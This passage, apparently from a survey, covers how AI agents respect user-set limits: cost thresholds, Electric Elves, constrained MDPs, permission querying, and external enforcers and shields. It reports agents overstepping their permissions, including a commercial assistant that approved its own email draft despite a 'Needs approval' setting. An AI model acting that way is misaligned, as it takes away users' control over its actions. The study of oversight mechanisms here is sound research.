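p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G) = p · u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A, ¬G)

Write b for the benefit of acting when she wants help, u(A, G) − u(¬A, G), and c for the harm of acting when she doesn't, u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G). Solving for p gives the threshold

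p* = c / (c + b)

LookOut should act if p is above the threshold p*. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, p* is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, p* is 0.9.

Asking is a third option. It usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, and less good than acting when she does. With invented values:

| Option | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
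|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Comparing the options in pairs shows that asking becomes better than doing nothing at p = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and acting becomes better than asking at p = 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. The agent therefore asks when p is between these two thresholds.

Much of the method's appeal is that these values can vary with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help is worse when she is in a hurry. If concentration lowered the value of an unwanted question from 0.7 to 0.5, the agent would start asking at a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.29. A rule to ask about every message that mentions a meeting would interrupt her just as often while she was concentrating.

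But p* is below 1 for any finite harm, as long as acting has some benefit, so an agent that is sure enough of its user's wishes will act however bad a mistake would be. To prevent this, someone has to set the threshold so high that no probability can exceed it. LookOut let users specify either the values or the thresholds, and it had a manual mode in which it acted only when the user clicked its icon. Manual mode amounts to a very broad hard constraint, because it rules out every action the user has not started herself.

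LookOut's mistakes also did little harm. It opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit before saving, and if it couldn't identify the day, it showed her the whole week. Most of its mistakes just opened a window she didn't want. If she ignored a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Nobody else was affected, whereas Friday's silence left colleagues waiting in a meeting room.

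### Planning for a user who may not answer

Scerri and colleagues therefore had to plan for what would happen after the agent asked a question. They describe the agent's options as strategies, or sequences in which the agent can hand over a decision, take it back and delay the meeting. A strategy's value depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to have replied by each moment, how quickly waiting becomes harmful, and the harm and benefit of delaying the meeting.

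Consider the strategy of asking the user and deciding without her if she hasn't replied by time T. Its expected value is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) · [Q_user − W(t)] dt + S(T) · [Q_agent − W(T)]

The first term covers replies that come in time, and the second covers the case where none does. Here f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, S(T) is the probability of no reply by T, W(t) is the cost of having waited until t, and the two Qs are the values of the user's and the agent's decisions. Scerri and colleagues suggest finding the best moment by differentiation. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

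W′(T) = [f(T)/S(T)] · (Q_user − Q_agent)

An agent waiting for a user's reply should compare the loss from waiting a little longer with the expected benefit. That benefit is the rate at which a reply is likely to arrive, given that none has come yet, multiplied by how much better the user's decision would be. If the loss grows with time, the agent should wait until it equals the benefit.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points more than Friday's. At her workstation she replies in five minutes on average, a rate of 0.2 per minute, so Friday should stop waiting once the cost is rising by 2 points a minute. On a handheld she takes an hour on average, so the threshold falls to about 0.17 points a minute, whereas the old timeout was the same on both devices.

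Delaying the meeting gives the user more time to reply before her colleagues start to wait. Scerri et al. found that this is most useful when her chance of replying is neither very low nor very high. The extra time is wasted if she is unlikely to answer at all, and unnecessary if she is about to answer.

They used approximate figures from the office to compare some strategies:

| Strategy | Small meeting, user active and in her office | Large meeting, user passive and away from the department |
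|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | −2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ask, then decide | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, delay, then decide | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The enormous loss comes from assuming that waiting costs grow exponentially, so it shouldn't be taken literally. The useful result is that the best strategy depends on the meeting and on where the user is. The model behind these figures leaves out the chance that she moves while Friday is waiting for her. The MDP includes that chance, and its policy gives the best action for whatever situation comes next. For the small meeting, the MDP's plan was to delay twice, ask, delay again and then decide.

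Weighing costs also produced behaviour that a simple rule would miss. When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for moving a meeting, Friday asked the user most often at intermediate values. It could risk moving the meeting without asking when the penalty was low and safely leave it in place when the penalty was high, so it needed the user's judgement only in between.

### The record in Electric Elves

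The best evidence for this approach is that none of the four failures recurred after the MDP replaced the decision trees. Scerri and colleagues attribute this to the costs in the model. For example, the model assigned such a large cost to a wrong cancellation that Friday asked its user before cancelling. They describe the remaining mistakes as minor, typically handing over a decision a few minutes earlier than necessary. For most users, Friday still made at least half of the delays on its own.

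This before-and-after comparison of the decision trees and the MDP had no control group. Scerri and colleagues do not report how many meetings the trees handled, so the failure rates cannot be compared. The designers also knew about the four failures when they wrote the reward function, so the record partly shows that they fixed known problems. The users' own rules would also have prevented some mistakes, whatever the costs in the model.

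The number of meetings was too small to judge the risk of rare disasters. Suppose the MDP handled all of the nearly 700 meetings that Scerri and colleagues counted, and each carried the same independent chance of a catastrophic error. If that chance were one in 230, there would still be about a 5% probability of seeing no catastrophe in 700 meetings. At about a hundred meetings a month, that error rate would mean a catastrophe roughly every ten weeks.

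The record also doesn't test weighing costs on its own, because the designers' infinite penalty on a fourth delay, itself a hard constraint, made a repeat of the 50 delays impossible whatever Friday estimated. Scerri and colleagues credit Friday's planning, since one long delay costs less than many short ones, and that may well have been enough. But the plan for the small meeting used three delays, the most the designers allowed, so the finite costs did not always keep Friday far from the limit. The designers could have set any finite price they liked on a fourth delay, and they chose to forbid it. (Convenience may have played a part, since a limit on delays also keeps the number of states down.)

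### A penalty on noon

The noon example shows what a finite penalty can and cannot do. Let q be the chance that the meeting slips to noon if the agent delays it to 11:45 and waits, and let K be an extra penalty for ending up at noon. Delaying is then worth

−1 + 10(1 − q) + (8 − K)q = 9 − (2 + K)q

Asking is still worth 6.5, so the agent avoids the risk of noon only if

K > 2.5/q − 2

| Chance of slipping to noon | Penalty needed |
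|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 23 |
| 0.05 | more than 48 |
| 0.01 | more than 248 |
| 0.001 | more than 2,498 |

Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 50. At first the agent estimates the chance of a slip at 0.1, so it asks. Over several months it observes that delayed meetings rarely slip again and lowers its estimate to 0.01. It now delays the meeting without asking, although the penalty and the user's reasons for avoiding noon haven't changed. With the hard rule, it would still ask.

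A supporter of weighing costs would call this an improvement. The expected penalty is now only half a point, while delaying gains about 2.5 points over asking. If 50 points accurately reflects how bad a noon meeting is for the user, she should be glad that the agent has stopped bothering her over a one-in-a-hundred risk.

That argument is sound if 50 is right, but the user can't easily tell whether it should be 50 or 500. She also can't work out what penalty would make the agent obey, because that depends on a probability inside the agent's model. She could choose a million to be safe, but the agent would then avoid any chance of noon above about one in 400,000. That is close to a hard rule, and she would lose the exceptions the penalty was meant to allow.

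Finite penalties have a clear advantage when the agent cannot avoid all risk of breaking the rule. Suppose asking carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up at noon, and delaying a one-in-ten chance. Both options now risk breaking the rule, so under the ordering that Scerri and colleagues published for user-written rules, the agent compares their utilities and chooses to delay. With a penalty of 50, delaying is worth 3.8 and asking about 6.45, so the agent asks. An infinite penalty would not help, because it makes both options infinitely bad. Under a better version of the hard rule, the agent would choose the action least likely to break the rule whenever no action is certain to keep it.

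### Limits on the total amount of violation

A constrained MDP is a compromise between penalties and absolute rules. It keeps the costs of violations separate from the rewards, and the agent maximises its reward subject to a limit, or budget, on the total cost. For the lunch rule, each meeting that ends up at noon could have a cost of 1. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compares three main kinds of limit, where C is the total cost and B is the budget:

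| Kind of limit | Definition | Example for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[C] ≤ B | No more than one noon meeting on average |
| Chance | P(C > B) ≤ δ | At most a 5% chance of more than one noon meeting |
| Almost sure | P(C ≤ B) = 1 | Never more than one noon meeting |

Each kind also has an "anytime" version, in which the limit must hold at every step and not only at the end.

An expectation limit has a practical advantage over a penalty. The user can say how many noon meetings she would tolerate without having to assign a penalty to each one, and the algorithm works out the trade-off. Suppose she allows an average of 0.05 noon meetings each time she is late, and the chance of a slip is 0.1. Always delaying would exceed the limit and always asking would give up more value than necessary, so the best policy is to choose at random, delaying half the time and asking half the time,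 for an expected value of 7.65. This has the same effect as a penalty of exactly 23, at which the two options tie, but the algorithm finds that number for her. If the estimated chance of a slip falls to 0.01, the agent can delay every time and stay within the limit.

A limit on the average does little to constrain any particular day. An agent can keep to an average of one noon meeting a month by causing one every month, or by causing none in 99 months and a hundred in the next. It also has an incentive to use its allowance where breaking the rule gains the most, which could be the day the user has to collect her child. She would miss the pickup even though the agent had kept its constraint. A chance limit makes bad months rare, but doesn't limit how bad they can be. An almost-sure limit applies to every possible course of events, and with a budget of zero it is the same as the forbidden-state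 constraint in Electric Elves.

McMahan's equations show why these limits behave so differently. To find the future cost of an action, an expectation limit averages the costs of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. An almost-sure limit takes the largest cost among all next states with a probability above zero, however unlikely. If violations cost 1 and everything else costs 0, taking the largest cost has the same effect as the true-or-false entry F.

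Planning with a budget can be much harder than planning with a penalty. If the policy may choose at random, linear programming can efficiently find the best policy under expectation limits. But such a policy may treat two identical late arrivals differently, and a user might object to that. If the policy must be deterministic, even one limit makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. McMahan gives an efficient approximation that covers all three kinds of limit, provided the number of limits is fixed. The resulting policy does at least as well as the best policy within the budget, but may exceed the budget by a small amount.

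A forbidden state avoids most of this difficulty because its budget is zero, so the agent doesn't have to track how much it has used or decide where to use the rest.

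## The case for asking users about their limits

A rule against noon meetings protects a user only if she thinks to write it. Penalties and budgets have the same weakness, because someone has to know that noon matters before setting either one. A user who collects her child at lunchtime may never mention it, because her colleagues have never booked that hour, and so she discovers that she needed a rule only when her agent moves a meeting to noon.

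One response is for the agent to treat everything the user has not explicitly permitted as forbidden, and to ask about the limits that affect its plan. This reverses the default in Weld and Etzioni's language, in which an agent may disturb anything that no constraint protects. But an agent that needs permission for every change can do very little without asking, and it can't ask about everything, so most research on this approach is about which questions to ask.

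### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to turn off a switch without upsetting its user. They represent a state as a list of features, such as the robot's location, the position of each box and whether the carpet is clean. The robot sorts these features into three groups. It knows it may change the free features and must never change the locked ones. The rest are unknown because the user has not mentioned them. The user has only two groups, because she could say of any feature whether she minds it changing.

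Until it learns more, the robot treats unknown features as locked. Its best policy under that restriction is called safely optimal. Zhang and colleagues find it by linear programming, with a variable x(s, a) for the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, giving less weight to later times if the model discounts the future. The program maximises

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the reward, and it sets x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. Other conditions keep x consistent with the transition probabilities. If the expected number of visits to a state is zero, so is the probability of a visit, which makes this as strict as a forbidden-state constraint in Electric Elves.

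The default works better for carpets than for meetings. Zhang and colleagues assume that features stay the same unless the robot changes them, so a robot that stands still breaks no limit. When Friday does nothing, its user's colleagues keep waiting, and she has permitted neither the wait nor a delay. Under the default, though, a feature stays locked if the user doesn't answer a question about it, whereas under its old timeout, Friday took silence as permission.

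### Finding the questions that could matter

The robot's quickest route to the switch crosses a clean carpet and makes it dirty. Its three other main routes all require opening an inner door. On the fastest of these, the robot also pushes one box aside. On the next fastest it pushes a different box, and on the slowest it walks around the boxes. The boxes may contain something fragile, and only the user would know whether they do. There are also a third box and an outer door, which none of these routes disturbs.

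To find out which features are worth asking about, the robot considers what it would do under different answers. A policy is dominating if it is best for some division of the unknown features into free and locked. The robot first supposes that all of them are free and finds the carpet route. It then supposes that the carpet is locked and finds the route that moves the first box and opens the inner door. If the first box is locked too, it finds the route that moves the second box, and if both boxes are locked, it finds the slow route around them. If the carpet and the inner door are both locked, none of the four routes is available.

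This leaves four relevant features: the carpet, the inner door and two of the boxes. The robot never asks about the third box or the outer door, because no answer about them could change its plan.

Four features can be locked in 16 combinations, and the number doubles with each additional feature. The robot can skip many combinations because their answers follow from earlier ones. For example, locking only the first box makes no difference while the carpet route is open, because that route doesn't touch the box. With these four features, the robot has to solve only 5 of the 16 combinations.

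### Choosing a few questions by minimax regret

Even four questions may be too many. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the robot may interrupt its user once, to ask about at most k features. Let Q be the features it asks about and C the features that are really free. Then u(Q, C) is the value of the best policy that changes no unknown features except those in both Q and C, because the robot may use a permission only if it asked for it. The maximum regret of Q is

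MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

where Q′ is any other set of k features. This is the most that the robot could lose by asking about Q when a different set would have been better. The robot asks the set with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose, with invented values, that the carpet route is worth 10, the two routes that move a box are worth 8 and 7, and the slow route through the inner door is worth 5. A very long route that changes nothing is worth 0. The robot may ask about two features.

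| Features asked about | Worst case | Value with the best questions | Value with these questions | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and inner door | Only the inner door and first box are free | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet and either box | Only the inner door and first box are free | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Inner door and either box | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both boxes | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 0 | 10 |

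The robot asks about the carpet and the inner door. Permission to move a box would be useless without permission to open the door. The calculation accounts for this without estimating how likely the user is to say yes, which is convenient for an agent that has no model of its user yet.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random positions, over 1,500 trials. They left one path free of carpets so that the robot always had a safe policy to improve on. Their algorithm found questions as good as those found by exhaustive search, in much less time. A simpler method that chose questions greedily did about as well for very short lists of questions but worse for longer ones. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

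Another example includes doors that the robot may open if it closes them again. The greedy method used both its questions on the same door, asking whether the robot could open it and whether the robot could leave it open. The minimax method asked about the door and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one step.

For larger problems the robot may have to approximate, and may then ask worse questions. Its actions remain safe, because it still plans its final route using only the features it knows to be free. But this guarantee requires the robot's list of features to include everything the user cares about. Zhang and colleagues mention a user whose cat escapes if a door is left open. A robot that has a feature for the door will ask about it, but the user may say yes without thinking of the cat.

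### When no plan is known to be safe

The 2018 method improves on a safe policy that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. Every way of reaching the switch now changes some feature that the robot doesn't know it may change, so it asks one question at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. The robot needs the probability that each feature is free to change, and it aims to ask as few questions as possible on average.

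One of their examples has two routes and three relevant features. In household terms, both routes cross a carpet, after which one requires moving a box and the other opening a door. The carpet is free with probability 0.5, and the box and the door with probability 0.6 each. It may seem natural to choose the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it most likely to be free. The robot would then begin with the box or the door, and it would ask 2.24 questions on average. If it begins with the carpet, the average is

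1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

Half the time the carpet is locked, which rules out both routes, so one question is enough. Otherwise the robot asks about the box, and about the door only if the box is locked.

To find such questions in general, the robot keeps two lists. The first contains the features that each route would change: {carpet, box} and {carpet, door}. The second contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were all locked: {carpet} and {box, door}. The robot has proved that no safe policy exists once every set in the first list contains a locked feature. It has found a safe policy once every set in the second list contains a free one. Zhang and colleagues treat both as set-cover problems, in which the aim is to deal with every set in a list using as few items as possible. The complication is that the robot can choose which feature to ask about but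 not what the answer will be. It therefore gives each feature a score for its expected progress on both lists:

score = P(free) × (share of blocking sets that contain it) + P(locked) × (share of routes that contain it)

The carpet scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while the box and the door score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the carpet first.

The score can mislead the robot when a safe policy is unlikely to exist. If the carpet is free with probability 0.9 but the box and the door with probability 0.1 each, the carpet still has the highest score, and the robot asks 2.71 questions on average. It would do better to ask about the box and the door first, because both are probably locked and it could then stop after two questions. A second scoring method, which estimates how many questions remain after each possible answer, lowers the average to 2.09. In both examples, the better order saves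 nearly a quarter of the questions.

In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, the two scoring methods asked almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and the scoring methods were far quicker. Neither these tests nor those of 2018 had human participants. The simulated user always answered, and always correctly.

When the robot proves that no safe policy exists, it tells the user that it cannot do the job safely. She may then decide that she doesn't mind a dirty carpet after all.

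### Learning which written rules a user would relax

A user may also change her mind about her rules when she sees their effects. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that treats a user's rules as open to revision. The user sets traffic rules for a mobile robot by marking one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid and speed-limit zones on a map of an industrial facility. The robot obeys all the rules at first. It then shows her pairs of routes for the same job, with the time each route takes and the rules it breaks, and she picks the route she prefers from each pair.

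In simplified form, the robot assumes that she chooses the route with the lower cost:

cost = travel time + Σ wₖ · nₖ

Here nₖ is the number of route segments that break rule k, and wₖ is a hidden weight, in units of time, for how much the user minds. Following a marked road earns a small credit. Suppose one route obeys every rule, while another saves 30 seconds by crossing one segment of an area to avoid. If she picks the faster route, that rule's weight is at most 30 seconds per segment. If she picks the slower one, it is at least that much. Each choice narrows the range of possible weights. At the end, the robot uses the highest weights that fit her answers, so it relaxes her rules no further than it has to.

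Wilde and colleagues tried this with 31 participants, 24 of them from the engineering faculty at the University of Waterloo. Each drew between 10 and 38 rules and then made up to 20 choices. All but one accepted at least one alternative to the route their rules produced, and on average they accepted the alternative in 44% of choices. The robot's jobs took 81% longer with the original rules than with no rules. After the choices, they took 55% longer than with no rules, so travel time fell by about 14%. People who had drawn more rules tended to accept more alternatives, and those whose rules had slowed the robot most gained most from the process.

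This is good evidence that people write rules without knowing how much time they will add. It is weaker evidence that people would relax the same rules at work. The facility was simulated, so nobody had to step out of a robot's way, and the screen showed the time saved next to every broken rule. The robot's behaviour also became slightly less predictable by Wilde and colleagues' measure, which matters to users who wrote their rules so that they would know what to expect.

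The choices also limited what participants could communicate. Some disliked both routes and had to pick the one they disliked less. Others rejected a route because it broke an important rule and a trivial one together, although they would have accepted breaking the trivial one alone. Almost half wanted to edit their rules directly during the process. Four of the 31 gave answers that contradicted each other under the cost formula. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) allows for inconsistent answers by using probabilities for the possible weights, but tests this version only in simulation. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) addresses the problem of narrow questions by letting an agent learn about side effects from several kinds of feedback, also in simulation.

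A more basic objection is that a rule is no longer inviolable if the agent can bargain over it. In the traffic study, every rule has a finite weight from the start, so all the rules are soft constraints. The robot also applies what it learns from one job to others. If a user lets it cut through a quiet storage area on one trip, the rule against doing so loses weight everywhere, and the robot may break it on a route she has never seen.

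One reply is to make some rules non-negotiable. Wilde and colleagues intend their method for rules that are not mandatory, and they give safety regulations as an example of mandatory ones. A user could mark her nursery pickup as mandatory and leave her dislike of Friday afternoon meetings open to offers. Another reply is that requiring consent can itself be a guarantee. An agent that may break a rule only with the user's consent in that particular case is much more constrained than one that may break it whenever its estimates favour doing so, though the strength of this guarantee depends on the quality of the user's answers.

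### How people answer

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested those answers with 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including booking a ride to the airport and answering email. Seven actions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what she had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

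The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the questions came, they mostly said yes:

| Group | Questions about the seven excessive actions | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 238 | 40% |
| Language model refers some actions | 308 | 46% |
| Own rules | 199 | 67% |

As a result, the group with its own rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while the group asked to approve each action blocked 60%. The "never" rules stopped all 31 excessive actions they covered, but the "ask" rules stopped only a third of theirs.

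An action beyond the task can be welcome, and a participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have been glad to have it. The approval rates are also not directly comparable, because people in the rules group saw a question only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Yan also recruited some of that group separately, after the initial random assignment. But the group's rules did not make outcomes match the preferences people had stated beforehand any better than the language model did, so it is hard to explain all the extra approvals as people getting what they wanted.

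The results are a problem for the view that an agent should ask, because people liked the "ask" option but it protected them far less from the assistant's excesses than "never" did. Participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, and a tired user might spend less. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people grant too many permissions when questions overwhelm them.

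Supporters of asking can reply that Yan's assistant asked badly. It asked the user each time it was about to take an action that fell under an "ask" rule. The robot in Zhang and colleagues' work asks before it starts, and only about features that could change its plan. A user with two questions may think harder about them than a user with eighteen. This is plausible, but these studies did not test it, and in Yan's experiment the group that was asked the most questions also refused the largest share of excessive actions.

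Others would remove most of the questions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) argues that constant interruptions defeat the purpose of automation, and that a system should make permission decisions on the user's behalf. This saves attention by going back to predictions about the user. An agent with a good record of her past permissions could safely skip many questions, but it would be least reliable about the limits she has never had occasion to mention, which were the reason for asking in the first place. (An agent can also use the thresholds from cost-weighing designs to decide when a question is worth the interruption.)

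Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to ask constantly or to leave decisions to a language model that users could barely control. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, so users with that setting could not be sure that every action had waited for their approval. In one test it created an email draft this way, and when asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt.

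An agent that asks users about their limits must also let them change their answers. Turning each reply into a standing rule spares users from repeated questions, but a hasty yes then applies indefinitely. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The commercial agents generally did better, though Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, did not let users withdraw its access to a folder within a session once they had granted it.

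## The case for enforcing rules outside the learning agent

When Claude created an email draft under its "Needs approval" setting, the model that proposed the action also decided that the user had approved it. Electric Elves had a milder version of the same arrangement. Friday's planner used the same model of the user and the office to find the best policy and to work out which actions the user's rules excluded. If that model had wrongly treated a delay to noon as impossible, the planner would not have excluded any actions to prevent one.

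On the fourth view, a rule is inviolable only if something other than the learning agent enforces it. A separate component sits between the agent and the calendar, the mailbox or the road, and checks each action before it takes effect. This component doesn't have to learn, so it stays the same while the agent's estimates change. It can also be short enough for a person to read in full, unlike a large learned model. Even if the agent is badly trained, buggy or malicious, the rule will hold as long as every action has to pass through the component and the component can recognise the forbidden ones.

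### Rules kept apart from the agent's code

Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues describe an early system of this kind in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition developed KAoS in the early 2000s with funding from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. KAoS stores its rules separately from the code of the agents they govern. (Its developers call the rules policies in the everyday sense, not the MDP sense.) A rule can be an authorisation, which permits or forbids a type of action, or an obligation, which requires an action or waives such a requirement.

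One example rule prohibits members of a group called Arabello-HQ from sending unencrypted messages to anyone outside the group. It specifies the type of action, the sender, the destination, a priority number, the time of the last update and where the rule is enforced. The rule is stored as dozens of lines of markup, but administrators only choose from menus.

Rules can cover broad or narrow types of action, so KAoS needs a record of how these types are related, for instance that sending an unencrypted email is a kind of communication. It stores such facts in a structured vocabulary of 79 classes and 41 properties, which each application extends. A theorem prover uses the vocabulary to find conflicts, where rules make the same action both permitted and forbidden, both required and exempt, or both required and forbidden.

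KAoS settles a conflict in favour of the rule with the higher priority and the more recent update, or refers it to an administrator. It then cuts the losing rule down to the cases that the winning rule leaves alone. Think of each rule as a product of sets, one for the actors it covers and one for each feature of the action. If the losing rule covers A₁ × … × Aₙ and the winning rule covers B₁ × … × Bₙ, what remains of the losing rule is n pieces, and the k-th piece is

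(A₁ ∩ B₁) × … × (Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Bₖ₋₁) × (Aₖ \ Bₖ) × Aₖ₊₁ × … × Aₙ

where Aₖ \ Bₖ is the part of Aₖ outside Bₖ. Suppose a user lets her calendar agent and her travel agent move any meeting at any hour, and later forbids the calendar agent to move client meetings in the morning. Three permissions remain. The travel agent may still move anything, while the calendar agent may move other meetings at any hour and client meetings in the afternoon. KAoS keeps a link to the original permission, so it can be recovered if she deletes the prohibition.

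Preferring recent rules makes sense for ordinary preferences but is risky for limits. If two rules have the same priority, a permission that a user grants in a hurry on Friday can create an exception to a prohibition she wrote carefully on Monday. To make sure the prohibition always holds, she would need to give it a priority that no later rule could match.

Programs called guards carry out the rules, each in one computing environment. When a guard receives a new rule, it looks for an enforcer, a piece of code that can intercept the type of action the rule covers, check it against the rules and block it if necessary. Administrators can add, edit and delete rules while the agents are running, and can also add new enforcers. The editing tool lists only actions that some enforcer can intercept, so nobody can adopt a rule that nothing would enforce. Enforcers that keep their own copies of the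 rules go on working if the connection to the central directory fails.

An enforcer sometimes lacks a detail of an action, such as the recipient of a message. KAoS then assumes that the action matches any prohibition that depends on that detail and doesn't match any permission that depends on it. If no rule applies, the default for the agent's group either permits or forbids the action.

Enforcers in the operating system or virtual machine are the most powerful because they apply to every program that runs there, however its author wrote it. Other enforcers work only if programmers build a governed component into their agents. Agents without that component typically get very few permissions.

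Obligations are much harder to enforce from outside, because a guard can block an action but can't make an agent act. If an agent has to report its status every five minutes, Uszok and colleagues expect an enforcer to notice a missing report afterwards and then try to fix the problem or reduce the agent's permissions. The version they describe enforced only authorisations. Friday's planner could handle obligations better, since it took requirements into account when choosing its policy.

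KAoS also evaluates each action by itself, with no model of where it might lead. It could forbid Friday from moving a meeting to noon, but it would allow the earlier delay that left noon as the only option. Uszok and colleagues report that KAoS resolved conflicts in a fraction of a second and that adding a rule to the theorem prover took roughly ten times as long, but they do not report how many violations the system prevented.

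### Shields that look ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes an outside component, called a shield, that looks ahead. The agents use reinforcement learning, so they learn by trial and error from rewards. An agent driving a car toward a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and it can't learn this by driving over. The shield therefore works out in advance which actions are safe, using a rule in temporal logic and a rough model of how the environment can behave.

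Temporal logic describes sequences of events. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". For a water tank, G(level < 100) requires the level to stay below 100 litres. A rule to protect the valve from wear is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

which requires a valve that closes to stay closed for at least three steps, each lasting a second. The method handles only safety rules, meaning rules whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. "Ask the user within five minutes" is such a rule. "Ask the user eventually" is not, because there is never a moment at which the agent has definitely broken it.

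In this example, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow into the tank while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The shield enforces two thresholds that no one wrote into the rule. It prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate with no outflow would bring the level to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

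To find such thresholds, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the agent then chooses an action. The winning region W contains every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the environment could force the agent out of the set. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield then permits

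{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where g is its current state, l is what it has just observed and δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows action a.

This is the same backwards reasoning as constraint propagation in Electric Elves, but the shield has its own model. The tank's agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield's model leaves energy out, so the agent can revise its estimates without changing the list of permitted actions. Unlike KAoS's guards, a shield can also make an agent act by leaving it only one option, as when the tank is nearly empty and the valve has to open.

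Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as its model allows. It removes an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, taking that action would create a chance of breaking the rule that no later choice could eliminate. A cruder model is consistent with more environments, so a shield that uses one removes more actions.

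The guarantee depends on the model covering everything that can happen. If water flows in at 3 litres a second, a rate the model doesn't cover, the tank may overflow. The published construction counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent, so after such an event the shield permits every action. This is convenient for the proof, but a user would probably prefer the system to stop and alert her.

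### Filtering choices and correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions, so any learning method that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary MDPs will find the best policy the shield allows.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose an action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works even with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But if the agent is still learning, designers have to decide what it should learn from an action that it chose but the shield replaced.

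When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer can punish the agent for the unsafe choice. The agent then tends to avoid that choice, though this isn't guaranteed. The designer can instead credit the unsafe choice with the safe action's reward, but this gives the agent no reason to stop making that choice. An assistant trained this way might try to move a meeting to noon every day, because the shield replaces each attempt with a sensible question to the user and the attempt gets the reward. Without the shield, the next attempt would succeed. The shield has to stay on permanently in either case, but removing it is more dangerous in the second.

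Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions from a single step. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the shortest route, while agents that submitted one action or received punishments found worse ones.

The other experiments used a second grid, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. In one grid, large penalties for unsafe actions kept an unshielded agent from reaching the highest reward, which the shielded agent reached. All of these were simulations with simple rules, and the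 grid shields used exact models of their environments.

The timing of a rule also matters. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents trained with a shield against agents given one only after training, on problems such as cruise control and an oil pump. The agents trained with the shield performed better because they had learned to do well within its limits. The others might have learned a strategy that conflicted with the shield, which could make its corrections more damaging. A personal assistant usually receives a new rule after it has already learned, because its user writes the rule after months of use. The rule can take effect at once, but the agent may need more training to work well under it.

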